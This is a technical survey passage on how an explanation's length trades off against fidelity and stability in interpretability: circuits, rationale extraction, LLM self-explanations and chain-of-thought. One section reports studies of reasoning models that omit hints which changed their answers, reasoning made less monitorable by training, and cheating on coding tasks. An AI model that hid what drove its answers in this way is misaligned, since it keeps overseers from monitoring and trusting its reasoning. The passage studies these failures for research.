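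The gap rule for short lists also applies to circuits. Suppose the cut-off is 0.10, two connections have true average effects of 0.12 and 0.08, and each effect varies between inputs with a standard deviation of 0.2. Each connection has a 16% chance of landing on the wrong side of the cut-off with 100 inputs, but less than a 0.1% chance with 1,000. A circuit with hundreds of connections near the cut-off will therefore change noticeably between small samples, though its faithfulness may hardly change because those connections have similar effects.

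More stable circuits may also be more faithful. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used MIB to compare new methods. Combining several methods worked particularly well, and so did filtering out components whose contributions were unstable. A component that helps on some inputs and hurts on others may have a high average contribution only because of a few examples, so removing it can make a circuit smaller without making it much less faithful on new inputs.

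### Training networks to have small circuits

Researchers can also train networks to have smaller circuits. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights fixed at zero, so each component connects to only a few others. The researchers then removed as much of each network as they could while it still performed a set of simple tasks. The remaining circuits were, on average, about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary networks with a similar loss on general text.

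Within one sparse network, compactness and fidelity still trade off. The researchers could make a circuit as accurate as they liked by including more connections. When they removed the circuit and left the rest of the network intact, performance on the task fell severely. The circuits are therefore close to sufficient and also necessary. Many circuit studies test only sufficiency or only necessity.

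The two kinds of network had a similar loss, so a difference in capability doesn't explain the smaller circuits. But the similar loss doesn't show how much larger a sparse network has to be, or how much more compute it needs, to reach that loss. As with prototype models, getting a short explanation may partly mean accepting a less capable model. The circuits also explain the sparse network, not an ordinary one already in use. To address this, the researchers trained a sparse network together with an existing ordinary one, using linear maps that translate between their activations. An explanation of the ordinary network then depends on how faithful the translation is.

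A small circuit may also explain a weight's role in only one task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) points out that the same weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. The paper therefore tries to explain single weights across everything the model does. It could explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models, far more than in ordinary models.

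## Short explanations in text

Anyone can read a short text explanation, while even a small circuit takes an expert to interpret. A text explanation can be a passage copied from the input or new text that a language model writes about its own answer. Length affects these two kinds differently because developers can force a classifier to predict from the copied passage alone, but nothing forces a language model's answer to depend on the reasons it writes.

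### Predicting from an extracted passage

In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016), Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola divide the work between two networks. A selector reads the whole text and marks each word as kept or dropped. A predictor then reads only the kept words and gives the answer. They wanted the kept passage to be short and sufficient for the prediction. They assumed that a short passage is easy to interpret and concentrated on making it sufficient.

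The two networks train together to minimise the prediction error plus a penalty. In the version described in *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023), the penalty has one term for length and one for coherence, which researchers usually write as

$$\lambda_1\left|\frac{1}{l}\sum_{t=1}^{l} m_t-\alpha\right|+\lambda_2\sum_{t=2}^{l}|m_t-m_{t-1}| .$$

Here $l$ is the number of words in the text, and $m_t$ is 1 if the selector keeps word $t$ and 0 if it doesn't. The first term pulls the share of kept words towards a target α. With a target of 10%, it pulls the selector towards keeping 20 words of every 200-word review, even if 5 would be enough or the answer depends on 50. The second term counts the switches between kept and dropped words. A 20-word phrase from the middle of a review has 2 switches, while 20 scattered words have 40.

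The passage is sufficient by construction because the predictor receives only the passage. But this guarantee is weaker than that of a sufficient set, which preserves the prediction however the other features change. The selector still takes the whole text as input, so changing a word outside the passage can change which words it selects, and therefore the prediction.

The selector can also compute the verdict itself, without the passage showing how. Suppose a beer review rates aroma, taste and appearance, each equally likely to be good or bad, and the verdict is the majority rating. If the passage always contains the aroma rating, the predictor is right 75% of the time. If the selector instead uses all three ratings to choose one that agrees with the majority, the predictor is always right, and the passage is just as short. Three quarters of these reviews also contain an opposing rating,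 which the reader of the passage never sees.

In the extreme case, the selector could keep the word "the" from good reviews and "a" from bad ones, much as a self-explaining image network could learn a code of pixel positions.

Training gives the selector little guidance, because the only label is the correct answer for the whole text. The review *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes this as a difficulty of training the two networks together. The lack of guidance may also reduce rerun stability. If the predictor adapts to whichever words the selector keeps early in training, two runs could select different passages but reach similar accuracy.

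In *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020) write that models restricted to a concise passage tend to be less accurate than models that use the whole text. They report a better trade-off between conciseness and accuracy with their method, which selects sentences instead of words and has an adjustable setting for how many to keep. As with prototype models, the effect of compactness has to be measured by the model's accuracy, because sufficiency will look perfect at any length.

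In 2025, Bassan and colleagues trained film-review networks that lost little accuracy. But the networks predict from the whole review, so their design doesn't guarantee that the passages they give as explanations are sufficient for the prediction.

### Testing a model's own explanation

A language model can also explain its answer in its own words. Researchers usually call the fidelity of such text "faithfulness", and most measure whether the text mentions something that influenced the answer. This is one part of completeness, unlike the faithfulness of a circuit, which measures sufficiency.

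In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) tested 75 models from 13 families, most of them open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models date from early 2025 or earlier, so their scores are out of date, but the study's findings about length and measurement still apply.

The test, which Atanasova and colleagues introduced in 2023, inserts one word into a question and runs the model again. In one example, a text describes a teacher telling her students to be quiet in a museum. Qwen 2.5 72B classified the text as neither supporting nor contradicting the statement that she is trying to have her class enjoy a field trip. After the test inserted "exultantly" before "enjoy", the model's answer changed to "contradiction", and its explanation mentioned the new word.

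In another example, a man is sweeping the ground while someone else enters a building, and the model has to judge whether the man is outdoors. At first, the model was almost certain that the text didn't settle the question. After the word "greyish" was added to describe the building, the model gave a 94% probability that the text implies he is outdoors. Its explanation mentioned only the sweeping, although the added word had changed the answer.

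Siegel and colleagues inserted random adjectives and adverbs, kept the 5% of results that sounded most natural, and tested 20,000 insertions on each of three datasets of inference and common-sense questions. They also varied whether the prompt asked for the answer or the explanation first, whether it included human-written explanations as examples, and whether it asked for a particular length, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive".

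### Why longer explanations score differently

The original score is the share of answer-changing words that the explanations mention. Longer explanations tend to score higher because they mention more words of every kind. An explanation that repeats the whole question scores 100%, even though the reader can't learn from it which words mattered.

One correction is to use the correlation between whether a word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. Let $h$ be the share of answer-changing words that explanations mention, and $a$ the share of other inserted words that they mention. If a share $p$ of all insertions change the answer, and explanations mention a share $q$ of all inserted words, the correlation is

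$$\phi = (h-a)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}} .$$

Explanations that mention words regardless of their effect have $h = a$ and score zero. Siegel and colleagues found that this simple measure explained 92% of the variance in an earlier measure that requires the model's exact probabilities, while the original score explained only 9%.

However, the correlation favours short explanations when few insertions matter. The table compares two invented sets of explanations, both with a 30-point gap between $h$ and $a$.

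| Explanations | Answer-changing words mentioned | Other words mentioned | Correlation if 50% of insertions matter | Correlation if 1.4% matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 40% | 10% | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Comprehensive | 90% | 60% | 0.35 | 0.07 |

The original score strongly favours the comprehensive explanations. The correlation is equal for the two sets if half of the insertions matter, but higher for the concise ones if hardly any do, because mentioning almost any inserted word is then a false alarm. The 1.4% is the measured share of insertions that changed Qwen 2.5 72B's answer on one dataset. This model's concise explanations got higher correlations than its comprehensive ones, partly because a random adjective rarely matters.

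Siegel and colleagues address this by asking each model for explanations of several lengths, plotting $h$ against $a$ for each length, and measuring the area under the outer edge of the points. They call this area F-AUROC. It is 0.5 for explanations that carry no information about which words mattered and 1 for perfect ones, and it doesn't depend on how many insertions matter. Each row of the table gives 0.65 on its own, and a model that can produce both kinds of explanation gets 0.73.

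Within each family, larger models scored higher on this measure. All the measures rose with the models' accuracy on the underlying questions, and F-AUROC was the most strongly related to it. For Qwen 2.5, instructions about length mostly produced a trade-off, in which shorter explanations left out more of what mattered but mentioned less of what didn't. Larger models did better on both.

Human-written examples also affected how many inserted words the models mentioned, apparently because of the examples' length. People wrote short explanations for two of the datasets and long ones for the third. Models that imitated them mentioned fewer inserted words of both kinds on the first two datasets and more of both on the third. A comparison of two models' faithfulness may therefore mostly reflect the length of their explanations.

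The test misses synonyms, and it would count "the building being greyish is irrelevant" as a mention. Because it inserts one word at a time, it also can't detect a second reason that would have been enough by itself. Deletion tests have the same problem with "a OR b".

The questions also gave the model no reason to hide anything. Siegel and colleagues point out that a capable model might give its real reasons only because people find them plausible. Its explanations could then be much worse when people would disapprove of the real reason.

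### Reasoning written before the answer

Reasoning models write out their reasoning, or "chain of thought", before they answer. Unlike an explanation written afterwards, this text can influence the answer. Developers also use it to watch for misbehaviour. Two findings from 2025 about the length of this reasoning seem to contradict each other.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions and checked whether a model's reasoning mentioned a hint that had changed its answer. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, and that reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it. But in *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, meaning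 that a monitor, usually another language model, can more accurately predict a specific property of the model's behaviour.

Their score is the share of real cases that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of other cases that it leaves alone. A monitor that flags everything gets 0, and one that guesses at random gets 0.25. Hints need an adjustment because some models would have chosen the hinted answer anyway. Suppose a hint raises the share of matching answers from 25% to 85%. At least 60 of every 85 matching answers are then due to the hint, assuming it never pushes the model away from its answer. The monitor gets full credit for detection if it flags at least that share of the matching answers, about 71%.

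Guan and colleagues ran models at several levels of reasoning effort. The tasks included questions with hints, maths problems with few possible solution routes, and coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating. Monitorability tended to rise with the length of the reasoning. Monitors given only the reasoning did much better than monitors given only the model's actions and final answers.

The two findings can both be true, because comparing a model's texts with one another is different from giving the model more room to reason. In an invented example, a model gets equal numbers of easy and hard questions where a hint changes its answer:

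| Question | Reasoning effort | Length in tokens | Reasoning mentions the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Low | 500 | 60% |
| Hard | Low | 2,000 | 20% |
| Easy | High | 1,500 | 80% |
| Hard | High | 6,000 | 40% |

Raising the effort makes the model more faithful, increasing mentions of the hint from 40% to 60%. But within each level of effort, the longer texts are less faithful. Texts that mention the hint average 875 tokens at low effort and 3,000 at high effort, while those that don't mention it average 1,500 and 4,875. This is because hard questions make the model both reason longer and leave out the hint.

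Another possible cause is that a model can stop early if it openly follows a hint, but has to construct another argument for the same answer if it doesn't mention the hint. None of this proves that question difficulty or constructed arguments explain the real results. The studies also differ in most of their tasks and in how they score the text.

Comparing different models is less informative again. Young tested twelve open models and found 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer. These are the three models with the longest reasoning and the three with the shortest:

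| Model | Median length in tokens | Reasoning mentions the hint |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 3,818 | 56.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 3,290 | 81.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2,888 | 68.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 993 | 39.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 951 | 84.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 827 | 73.1% |

The rates average 69% for the first three models and 66% for the last three, so length barely predicts the rate here. The rates also depend on how the text is judged. Qwen3.5-27B's rate was 68.3% under Young's main judge, another language model, but 98.9% under a second procedure that started with a keyword search.

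*Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares eight ways of changing the reasoning of one model, Qwen3-4B, four of them meant to shorten it. Longer responses mentioned misleading cues more often, with a correlation of 0.63. This agrees with the OpenAI result, but if each method counts as one data point, a correlation that large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

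### What the final answer leaves out

Most users see only the final answer, which is much shorter than the reasoning. In Young's keyword search, about 88% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 29% of the answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 similar cases. In 55% of them only the reasoning mentioned the hint, in 0.5% only the answer did, and in 12% neither did. Users who read only the answer therefore miss most of the influence that the reasoning reveals.

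Models can sometimes give a longer explanation when asked. In preliminary tests for OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), Guan and colleagues asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used the hint in a meaningful way. They report that this improved monitorability, especially when the original reasoning was short. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the answer to the follow-up question and not the new reasoning.

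OpenAI also found that a smaller model using more reasoning effort could be slightly less capable but easier to monitor than a larger model using less. However, the smaller model needs more computation to achieve this, and OpenAI trained each model in the comparison only once.

### Training models to reason briefly

Long reasoning is slow and expensive, so developers train models to write less. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained three small models on competition maths problems with three methods:

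- ThinkPrune cuts off the text at a fixed limit during training and rewards only correct answers that fit, so it puts no pressure on texts that are already short.
- L1 includes a target length in the prompt and penalises any deviation from it, in either direction.
- GLP compares several responses to the same problem. Correct responses earn more if they are shorter than the others, but wrong ones earn nothing for being short.

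To measure faithfulness, they asked other models to predict how the trained model would answer a similar question. If $A_0$ is the accuracy of those predictions without the reasoning text and $A_1$ the accuracy with it, the score is

$$\frac{A_1-A_0}{1-A_0} .$$

A text that raises accuracy from 70% to 80% therefore achieves a third of the possible gain. This measures completeness in the sense of how well the text accounts for the model's behaviour on related inputs, which is broader than whether it mentions one hint.

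Lewis-Lim and colleagues ran L1 at three target lengths, and faithfulness fell significantly in eleven of the fifteen combinations of model and setting. On Olmo3-7B, L1 shortened the reasoning by about 70% and reduced the faithfulness score from 38% to about 21%. But GLP shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65% and raised its score from 30% to 33%. ThinkPrune shortened two models' reasoning by 29% and 42% without reducing their scores.

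Length does not seem to be the main cause of the change in faithfulness. If a model answers "yes" to a question in 60% of samples, no explanation can help anyone predict its answer more than 60% of the time. Training made many of the models less consistent in their answers. Across the fifteen combinations, the change in faithfulness had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the change in consistency, but only 0.46 with the change in length.

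The clearest example comes from a diabetes dataset. Before training, Olmo3-7B answered "yes" for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and "no" for 99% of the rest, and its reasoning named glucose as the deciding factor. After L1 training with a medium target length, it answered "yes" in 91% of samples for diabetic levels, about half for prediabetic levels and a quarter for normal ones. Its reasoning still presented a prediabetic glucose level as the main risk factor. The reasoning stayed much the same while the model's behaviour changed, and faithfulness fell from 77% to 12%.

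The text did get worse in one respect. When the model gave different answers to the two similar questions, its reasoning already misled the predictors slightly before training. Training lowered the predictors' accuracy on these cases by a further 3 to 8 points in ten of the fifteen combinations.

Monitorability declined less. In one test, the model learned a user's views before giving advice, and the monitor had to detect whether those views had influenced the advice. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. The second test added a misleading cue to medical questions, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a particular wrong answer. Most trained models lost 0.1 or less, but the three trained with L1's shortest target all lost more than 0.2. Qwen3-4B, for example, fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

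The amount of shortening relative to the original model was a better guide to these losses than the number of tokens, with a rank correlation of 0.68. Token count doesn't explain the losses, since Olmo3-7B with the shortest target still wrote more than Qwen3-8B did after ThinkPrune, but scored 0.49 against Qwen3-8B's 0.83. Mentioning a colleague's opinion takes only one sentence, so lack of room isn't necessarily why a text omits it.

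The shortened texts hid the cue's influence in two ways. With the shortest target, Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the cue, and the monitor classified 40% of its responses as ignoring it, up from 6%. Qwen3-4B more often used the cue to support a clinical argument, with lines such as "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma", and the share of such responses rose from 11% to 37%. A word search like the one Siegel and colleagues used would count these responses as mentioning the cue, although they misrepresent why the model chose its answer.

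Other results on length penalties are mixed. Lewis-Lim and colleagues report that MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found no consistent effect on monitorability from penalizing word count, while Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) found that penalizing length above a fixed limit reduced monitorability in toy tasks.

Guan and colleagues rewarded a model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. At first, monitorability fell mainly because the model wrote much less. Then the length levelled off, but monitorability kept falling as the reasoning filled with meaningless words such as "Weasel". Training can therefore make reasoning less informative without making it shorter.

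### Do short explanations vary more between samples?

Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured the consistency of answers, which differs from the rerun stability of self-explanations. A self-explanation is stable only if the model gives the same reasons each time it explains the same answer. Young turned off random sampling, as did Siegel and colleagues, so their experiments can't show how much the reasons vary across reruns.

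Length could affect stability in either direction. If a model has four equally good reasons and mentions a random selection each time, two explanations that each give one reason will have an average Jaccard overlap of 0.25. The average rises to 0.39 with two reasons, 0.63 with three and 1 with all four. But if the model always starts with the same main reason and varies only the minor ones, the shortest explanation will be the most stable.

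A fair test would hold the answer fixed, sample many explanations at each length, and compare the overlap in their reasons with the overlap expected by chance. It should also check that the recurring reasons are correct, since a model could give the same wrong reason every time.

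## Choosing how long an explanation should be

How long an explanation should be depends partly on what the reader needs it for. Subhash and colleagues compare a loan applicant with a scientist. The applicant wants to know what to change to get the loan and may have little time, so a short list is best, and every entry on it has to make a real difference. The scientist is examining a model that predicts how proteins interact. She can use her own knowledge to discard false entries, but she might miss a discovery if an entry is left out, so she may accept a longer list with some mistakes.

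Few researchers have tested such claims by changing one property of an explanation and measuring how well people then perform. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) name only a handful of studies that do this in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that compactness mattered when people had to predict a model's output, but other studies of that task pointed to fidelity instead. Lage and colleagues (2019) used three tasks to compare kinds of complexity, including an explanation's size and its number of "cognitive chunks" (roughly, ideas the reader has to hold in mind). Kulesza and colleagues (2013) suggested that to form a good mental model of a system, people may need explanations that are both faithful and simple.

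### Four kinds of explanation and three tasks

Nofshin and colleagues studied which property matters for which task. They built toy models whose workings they knew and made four kinds of attribution. All were as faithful as possible, but three also had to be sparse, stable, or both. Fidelity here means that a linear formula with the scores as weights reproduces the model's output near the input. Stability means input stability.

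The experiment first used simulated users, which were small decision trees trained on ten examples, and then tested the resulting predictions on people. The participants made decisions about imaginary aliens so that prior knowledge wouldn't help them. They received the explanations as advice from an "alien researcher". Of 287 people recruited online, 156 passed the comprehension checks. Each saw one kind of explanation, studied ten worked examples and answered 30 questions.

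| Task | Best for simulated users | All participants | Top-scoring half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model use a forbidden feature? | Faithful | Faithful beat the other three | Same |
| Will the output rise or fall if one feature changes? | Stable | Stable did not beat all the others, but it did beat sparse | Stable beat the other three |
| What will the output be? | Faithful and sparse, about equally | Faithful beat only the kind that was both sparse and stable | Faithful beat both stable kinds |
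| The same, under time pressure | Sparse | No significant differences | Sparse beat faithful |

In the forbidden-feature task, the model often depended on the forbidden feature only slightly, with a score of perhaps 0.05, so a sparse explanation could leave it out. One participant noticed that the researcher seemed to give the feature a score of 0 "even in the non-compliant examples", which made the short explanation wrong about the one feature an auditor needed to know about.

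For the question about changes, Nofshin and colleagues used a model with a steady trend and small fluctuations around it. Stable explanations described the trend, while faithful ones followed the fluctuations. However, some participants with stable explanations wrote that they had worked out the trend from the examples, not the explanations. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that unchanging explanations are easier to ignore. Stable explanations may therefore have helped partly by distracting people less.

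In the prediction task, the model relied on only one feature at a time, so a sparse explanation could be as faithful as a longer one. The sparse explanation measurably helped participants only when they had to hurry. Nofshin and colleagues think this could explain why earlier studies disagreed about compactness.

The evidence for this is thin. The groups had a median of ten people, and only 7 of the 17 differences seen in the simulation also appeared among all participants. Among the top-scoring half, 13 of the 17 appeared, but selecting people by their scores makes the usual significance tests too lenient. For example, if two kinds of explanation are equally good and ten people use each, the chance that the five best scores all come from the first group is 1.6%. Treating the top five from each group as ordinary samples would put that chance at only 0.4%. No difference went significantly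 in the opposite direction, which is more reassuring.

The explanations were also very short. In a printed example for the model in the prediction task, the full explanation has at most four nonzero entries and the sparse one has two, so the study can't show whether people do better with ten entries or fifty.

### Do user studies favour simple explanations?

Nauta and colleagues repeat a warning from Herman and from Ancona and colleagues that user studies are biased towards simple explanations that match what people expect. Participants may therefore give lower ratings to methods that follow the network's behaviour more closely. Suppose a bank's model relies on income and postcode. An explanation that names only income looks simple and sensible, and a participant who sees nothing else can't tell that postcode is missing.

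Gilpin and colleagues (2018), whom Nauta and colleagues cite, point out that when an explanation looks odd, the fault could lie in the model's reasoning or in the method that produced the explanation. They also consider it unethical to optimise an explanation to hide undesirable attributes. A developer who keeps shortening an explanation until users like it could hide such attributes by accident.

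Even a faithful explanation can't inform people who don't read it. Nofshin and colleagues gave participants only a few numbers to read, yet 131 of the 287 people they recruited failed the comprehension checks. Some of them may have been inattentive, but real users can be too.

The warning applies mostly to studies that ask people which explanation they prefer or find convincing. Nofshin and colleagues asked questions whose answers depended on the model, so a simple but wrong explanation could lower people's scores. But some participants did well by ignoring their explanations, and the study had no group without explanations to show how much the explanations contributed.

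Counting features can't replace user studies. Nauta and colleagues report that Doshi-Velez and Kim advise that automated measures work best after user studies have confirmed that people can understand that type of explanation.

### Setting a floor and taking the shortest explanation

One way to choose a length is to decide how much fidelity the task needs and take the smallest explanation that provides it. Effective complexity, a measure from Nguyen and Martínez (2020), follows this approach with a tolerance for error, while a minimum-size sufficient set allows no error. The approach also works with minimum levels for both fidelity and stability.

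In a hypothetical example, a team explains a classifier with lists of k features. It measures fidelity as sufficiency, the share of test inputs for which the listed features alone reproduce the model's decision, and requires at least 0.90. It measures rerun stability as the average Jaccard overlap between lists from different random seeds, and requires at least 0.80.

| k | Fidelity | List overlap | Meets both floors |
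|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.55 | No |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.85 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.93 | 0.70 | No |
| 8 | 0.97 | 0.90 | Yes |

The choice is k = 4. The list of six is more faithful but fails on overlap. By the gap rule, a likely reason is that the sixth and seventh features are nearly tied. Replacing one feature in a list of six gives an overlap of 0.71, so an average of 0.70 means two runs typically differ by about one feature.

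Replacing one feature lowers the overlap less in a longer list, so a longer list can have a higher average overlap and still change more often. If no two runs differ by more than one feature, an average overlap of 0.85 at k = 4 means that 38% of pairs of runs differ, while an average of 0.90 at k = 8 means that 45% do.

The measured fidelity at k = 4 is 0.91, which is also close to the floor of 0.90. With 100 test inputs, the standard error is about 0.03, so the true fidelity could easily be below the floor. With 10,000 inputs, the standard error is 0.003. The team should also choose k on one set of inputs and check it on another, since the size that looks best on the first set may do so by chance. It should try k = 3 before settling on 4.

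Average fidelity can hide a group of people who get poor explanations. If fidelity is 0.94 for nine tenths of applicants and 0.64 for the rest, the average is still 0.91. Subhash and colleagues use "homogeneity" for whether a property such as fidelity is the same across groups. A team concerned about homogeneity can apply the floor to each group separately, or let k vary so that harder cases get longer explanations.

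If the team required an overlap of at least 0.95, no size in the table would meet it. The team would then have to change the method, for example by drawing more samples or grouping near-copies, instead of looking for a better k.

### Reporting the whole curve

Different readers may need different floors. A reader who needs a fidelity floor of 0.95, for example, would choose k = 8 from the same table. If the team published only its result for k = 4, that reader couldn't make this choice, and nobody would learn that overlap drops at k = 6.

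Gilpin and colleagues, quoted by Nauta and colleagues, therefore want researchers to evaluate explanation methods along the curve "from maximum interpretability to maximum completeness". A curve also shows where the ranking of two methods reverses. Suppose a rival method has a fidelity of 0.88 at k = 2 and 0.92 at k = 8. It is better for a reader who will look at two features but worse for one who will look at eight.

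Averaging the curve into a single number avoids an arbitrary choice of k but loses this information. The average can also depend mostly on explanations too long for anyone to read, as it did for circuits in the MIB benchmark. A table of scores at a few readable sizes is usually more useful.

### Optimising a weighted sum

The third approach gives every property a weight and minimises the total loss. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, do this for attributions. They search directly for the best scores instead of adjusting the settings of a method such as LIME. With the inputs $x_n$ fixed in advance, one form of their objective is

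$$\min_{w}\;\lambda_F\sum_n\|w_n-\nabla f(x_n)\|^2+\lambda_R\sum_{n,n'}S_{nn'}\|w_n-w_{n'}\|^2+\lambda_C\sum_n\|w_n\|_1 .$$

Here $w_n$ is the list of scores for input $x_n$. The first term penalises differences from the model's gradient, which is their main measure of fidelity. The second penalises differences between the explanations of two inputs, weighted by the inputs' similarity $S_{nn'}$. The third is the lasso penalty. The user chooses the three weights $\lambda$.

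A small example shows the effect of the weights. Suppose two inputs have a similarity of 1, and the gradients for some feature are 1.0 and 0.2. With $\lambda_F=0.8$, $\lambda_R=0.2$ and no sparsity penalty, the best scores are 0.8 and 0.4. These scores differ by half as much as the gradients do, but each is 0.2 away from its gradient.

For a single input with no stability term, the solution moves every gradient towards zero by $\lambda_C/(2\lambda_F)$, stopping at zero. If $\lambda_C = \lambda_F$, gradients of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 become scores of 0.4, 0 and 0. Keeping the 0.9 unchanged and setting the other two to zero would give an equally short explanation, with a squared error of 0.26 instead of 0.51. The penalty therefore reduces fidelity more than shortening the explanation requires. LIME avoids this by recomputing the weights of the features that remain.

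Standard solvers for quadratic and linear programs can find the best scores when all the inputs are known beforehand. When requests for explanations arrive one at a time, Tadesse and colleagues use Gaussian-process regression, which treats the model's gradients at sampled points as noisy measurements of an unknown explanation function and estimates that function at the new input. This version handles fidelity, stability and smoothness (similar scores for neighbouring pixels), but not sparsity, so the method can control an explanation's length only when all the inputs are known beforehand.

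Tadesse and colleagues compared their method with SmoothGrad, LIME and two methods that also combine properties, using eight mathematical functions. On most of the functions, only their method covered the full range of trade-offs between fidelity and stability. One of the two combining methods mixes existing explanations, so its results are limited by the explanations it starts with. The other uses a random search and missed some of the trade-offs, including many of the low-complexity solutions for one function.

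SmoothGrad's noise setting turned out to be a poor way to control the trade-off. For $f(x)=x^3$, averaging the gradient over noise with standard deviation $\delta$ gives

$$3x^2+3\delta^2 .$$

More noise adds the same amount to every explanation, so all of them become less faithful but differ from one another exactly as much as before. For $f(x)=e^x$, the noise multiplies every gradient by $e^{\delta^2/2}$, which makes the explanations less faithful and increases the differences between them. Tadesse and colleagues observed both effects.

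Their method does better partly because it minimises the same losses that they use to score the methods. The comparison shows that direct optimisation works, but not that readers benefit. In the experiments with functions, they set the similarity of every pair of inputs to 1, so the stability term penalises different explanations even for inputs with nothing in common. This is stricter than input stability.

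The choice of weights also affects very short lists. On a cubic function, explanations with $\lambda$ at 0.1 and at 0.9 agreed on the most important feature 78% of the time. In the other 22% of cases, a reader who saw only one feature would get a different answer because of a setting that somebody else chose.

A weighted sum can also skip a length, whatever weights are used. If the score is fidelity minus $c$ for every feature, the best length in the invented table is k = 2 when $c$ is above 0.055, k = 4 when $c$ is between 0.015 and 0.055, and k = 8 when $c$ is below 0.015. It is never k = 6. Floors are easier to justify to someone outside the team, because "the list reproduces at least 90% of decisions" is easier to understand than "each feature subtracts 0.03 from the score".

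### Wrapper boxes

All of these procedures leave the model unchanged. In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease (2023) consider the case where the developer can also change how the model predicts. They pass a language model's internal representation of a text to a simple classifier, such as one that takes a vote among the most similar training texts. Those training texts are then the explanation.

Su and colleagues describe three cases, shown here with invented numbers:

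| Case | Texts that vote | Texts shown | What suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 15 | 15 | Simplicity |
| II | 15 | 5 | Fidelity |
| III | 5 | 5 | Predictive performance |

Fidelity here means completeness, the share of the voting texts that the reader sees. If each text votes correctly 70% of the time, independently of the others, a vote of 15 texts is right 95% of the time and a vote of five is right 84%. Case III would then lower accuracy by 11 percentage points.

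Real neighbours resemble one another, so their votes are not independent, and using fewer of them can reduce performance much less than it would if they were. Su and colleagues saw relatively small differences in performance over the narrow range of group sizes they tried. If five texts predict as well as 15, the developer loses nothing by using five. Performance, fidelity and simplicity conflict only when good predictions need more examples than a person can read.

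Case II can mislead people. If the 15 texts vote 8 to 7, most of the nearest five may be on the losing side, and the explanation would contradict the prediction. Su and colleagues suggest showing the nearest texts whose majority agrees with the prediction. That removes the contradiction but hides how close the vote was. Printing "8 of 15" beside the examples would restore much of that information in a few characters.

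On two text datasets, the simple classifiers performed about as well as the original language models. Between 12% and 27% of the comparisons showed a significant difference, and some of those favoured the simple classifier. However, the explanations are faithful to the simple classifier, not to the language model's own final step. Su and colleagues have not tested the three cases with users.

One of their classifiers also shows why the unit of size matters. It divides the training data into two or three clusters and gives a new text the label of the nearest one. The explanation seems extremely compact when counted in clusters, but a cluster's centre is a list of numbers that nobody can read, so its training texts have to serve as the explanation. On the larger dataset, changing a prediction meant removing a median of 140,523 texts from the training data, compared with about 78 for the classifier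 with voting neighbours.

### Comparing methods fairly

A comparison of two explanation methods should use explanations of the same size, because a longer one can look more faithful simply by being longer. It should also include random selections of that size. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) do both in *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, a benchmark for models that work on networks of linked items. They select the 10% of nearby links with the highest attribution scores. Then they test whether removing these links lowers the model's confidence and whether keeping them preserves the prediction, and subtract the result of the same tests on a random 10%.

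Some models improved on random links by an average of under 10 points, and the best by 31. Guo and colleagues repeated each test with five random seeds. On one dataset, a model's improvement was 5.4 points with a standard deviation of 5.7, so a single run could have shown a clear improvement or none. Guo and colleagues report fidelity separately from the benchmark's other measures instead of combining them all into one score.

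Explanations that keep the same percentage of links can differ in how much people have to read. A tenth of 20 links is two, while a tenth of 2,000 is 200. Studies that include people should also match the number of entries.

Stability should also be compared with a random baseline. If the classifier in the invented table has ten features, two random lists of eight have an average overlap of 0.67, and two random lists of four have 0.27. The measured overlaps were 0.90 for lists of eight and 0.85 for lists of four, so the shorter list is much further above chance, although its raw overlap is lower.

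A report of a comparison should also define exactly what each number measures. "Fidelity 0.91" could refer to sufficiency, surrogate agreement or the share of voting texts shown. A usable statement would be that keeping four listed features and setting the others to their averages reproduced the model's decision for 91% of 10,000 new inputs. The stability figure needs the same detail, including whether the input, the seed or the training data changed.

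A short explanation can also come with a longer one on request. An applicant might see four features, while an auditor opens the full list and finds the forbidden feature with its score of 0.05. This works best if the short list is the top of the long one. A surrogate refitted for each length may give the same feature a different weight in each version, or drop it from the longer one, leaving the reader to work out which version to believe. The short version still has to meet its own floors, because many readers may never open the long one.
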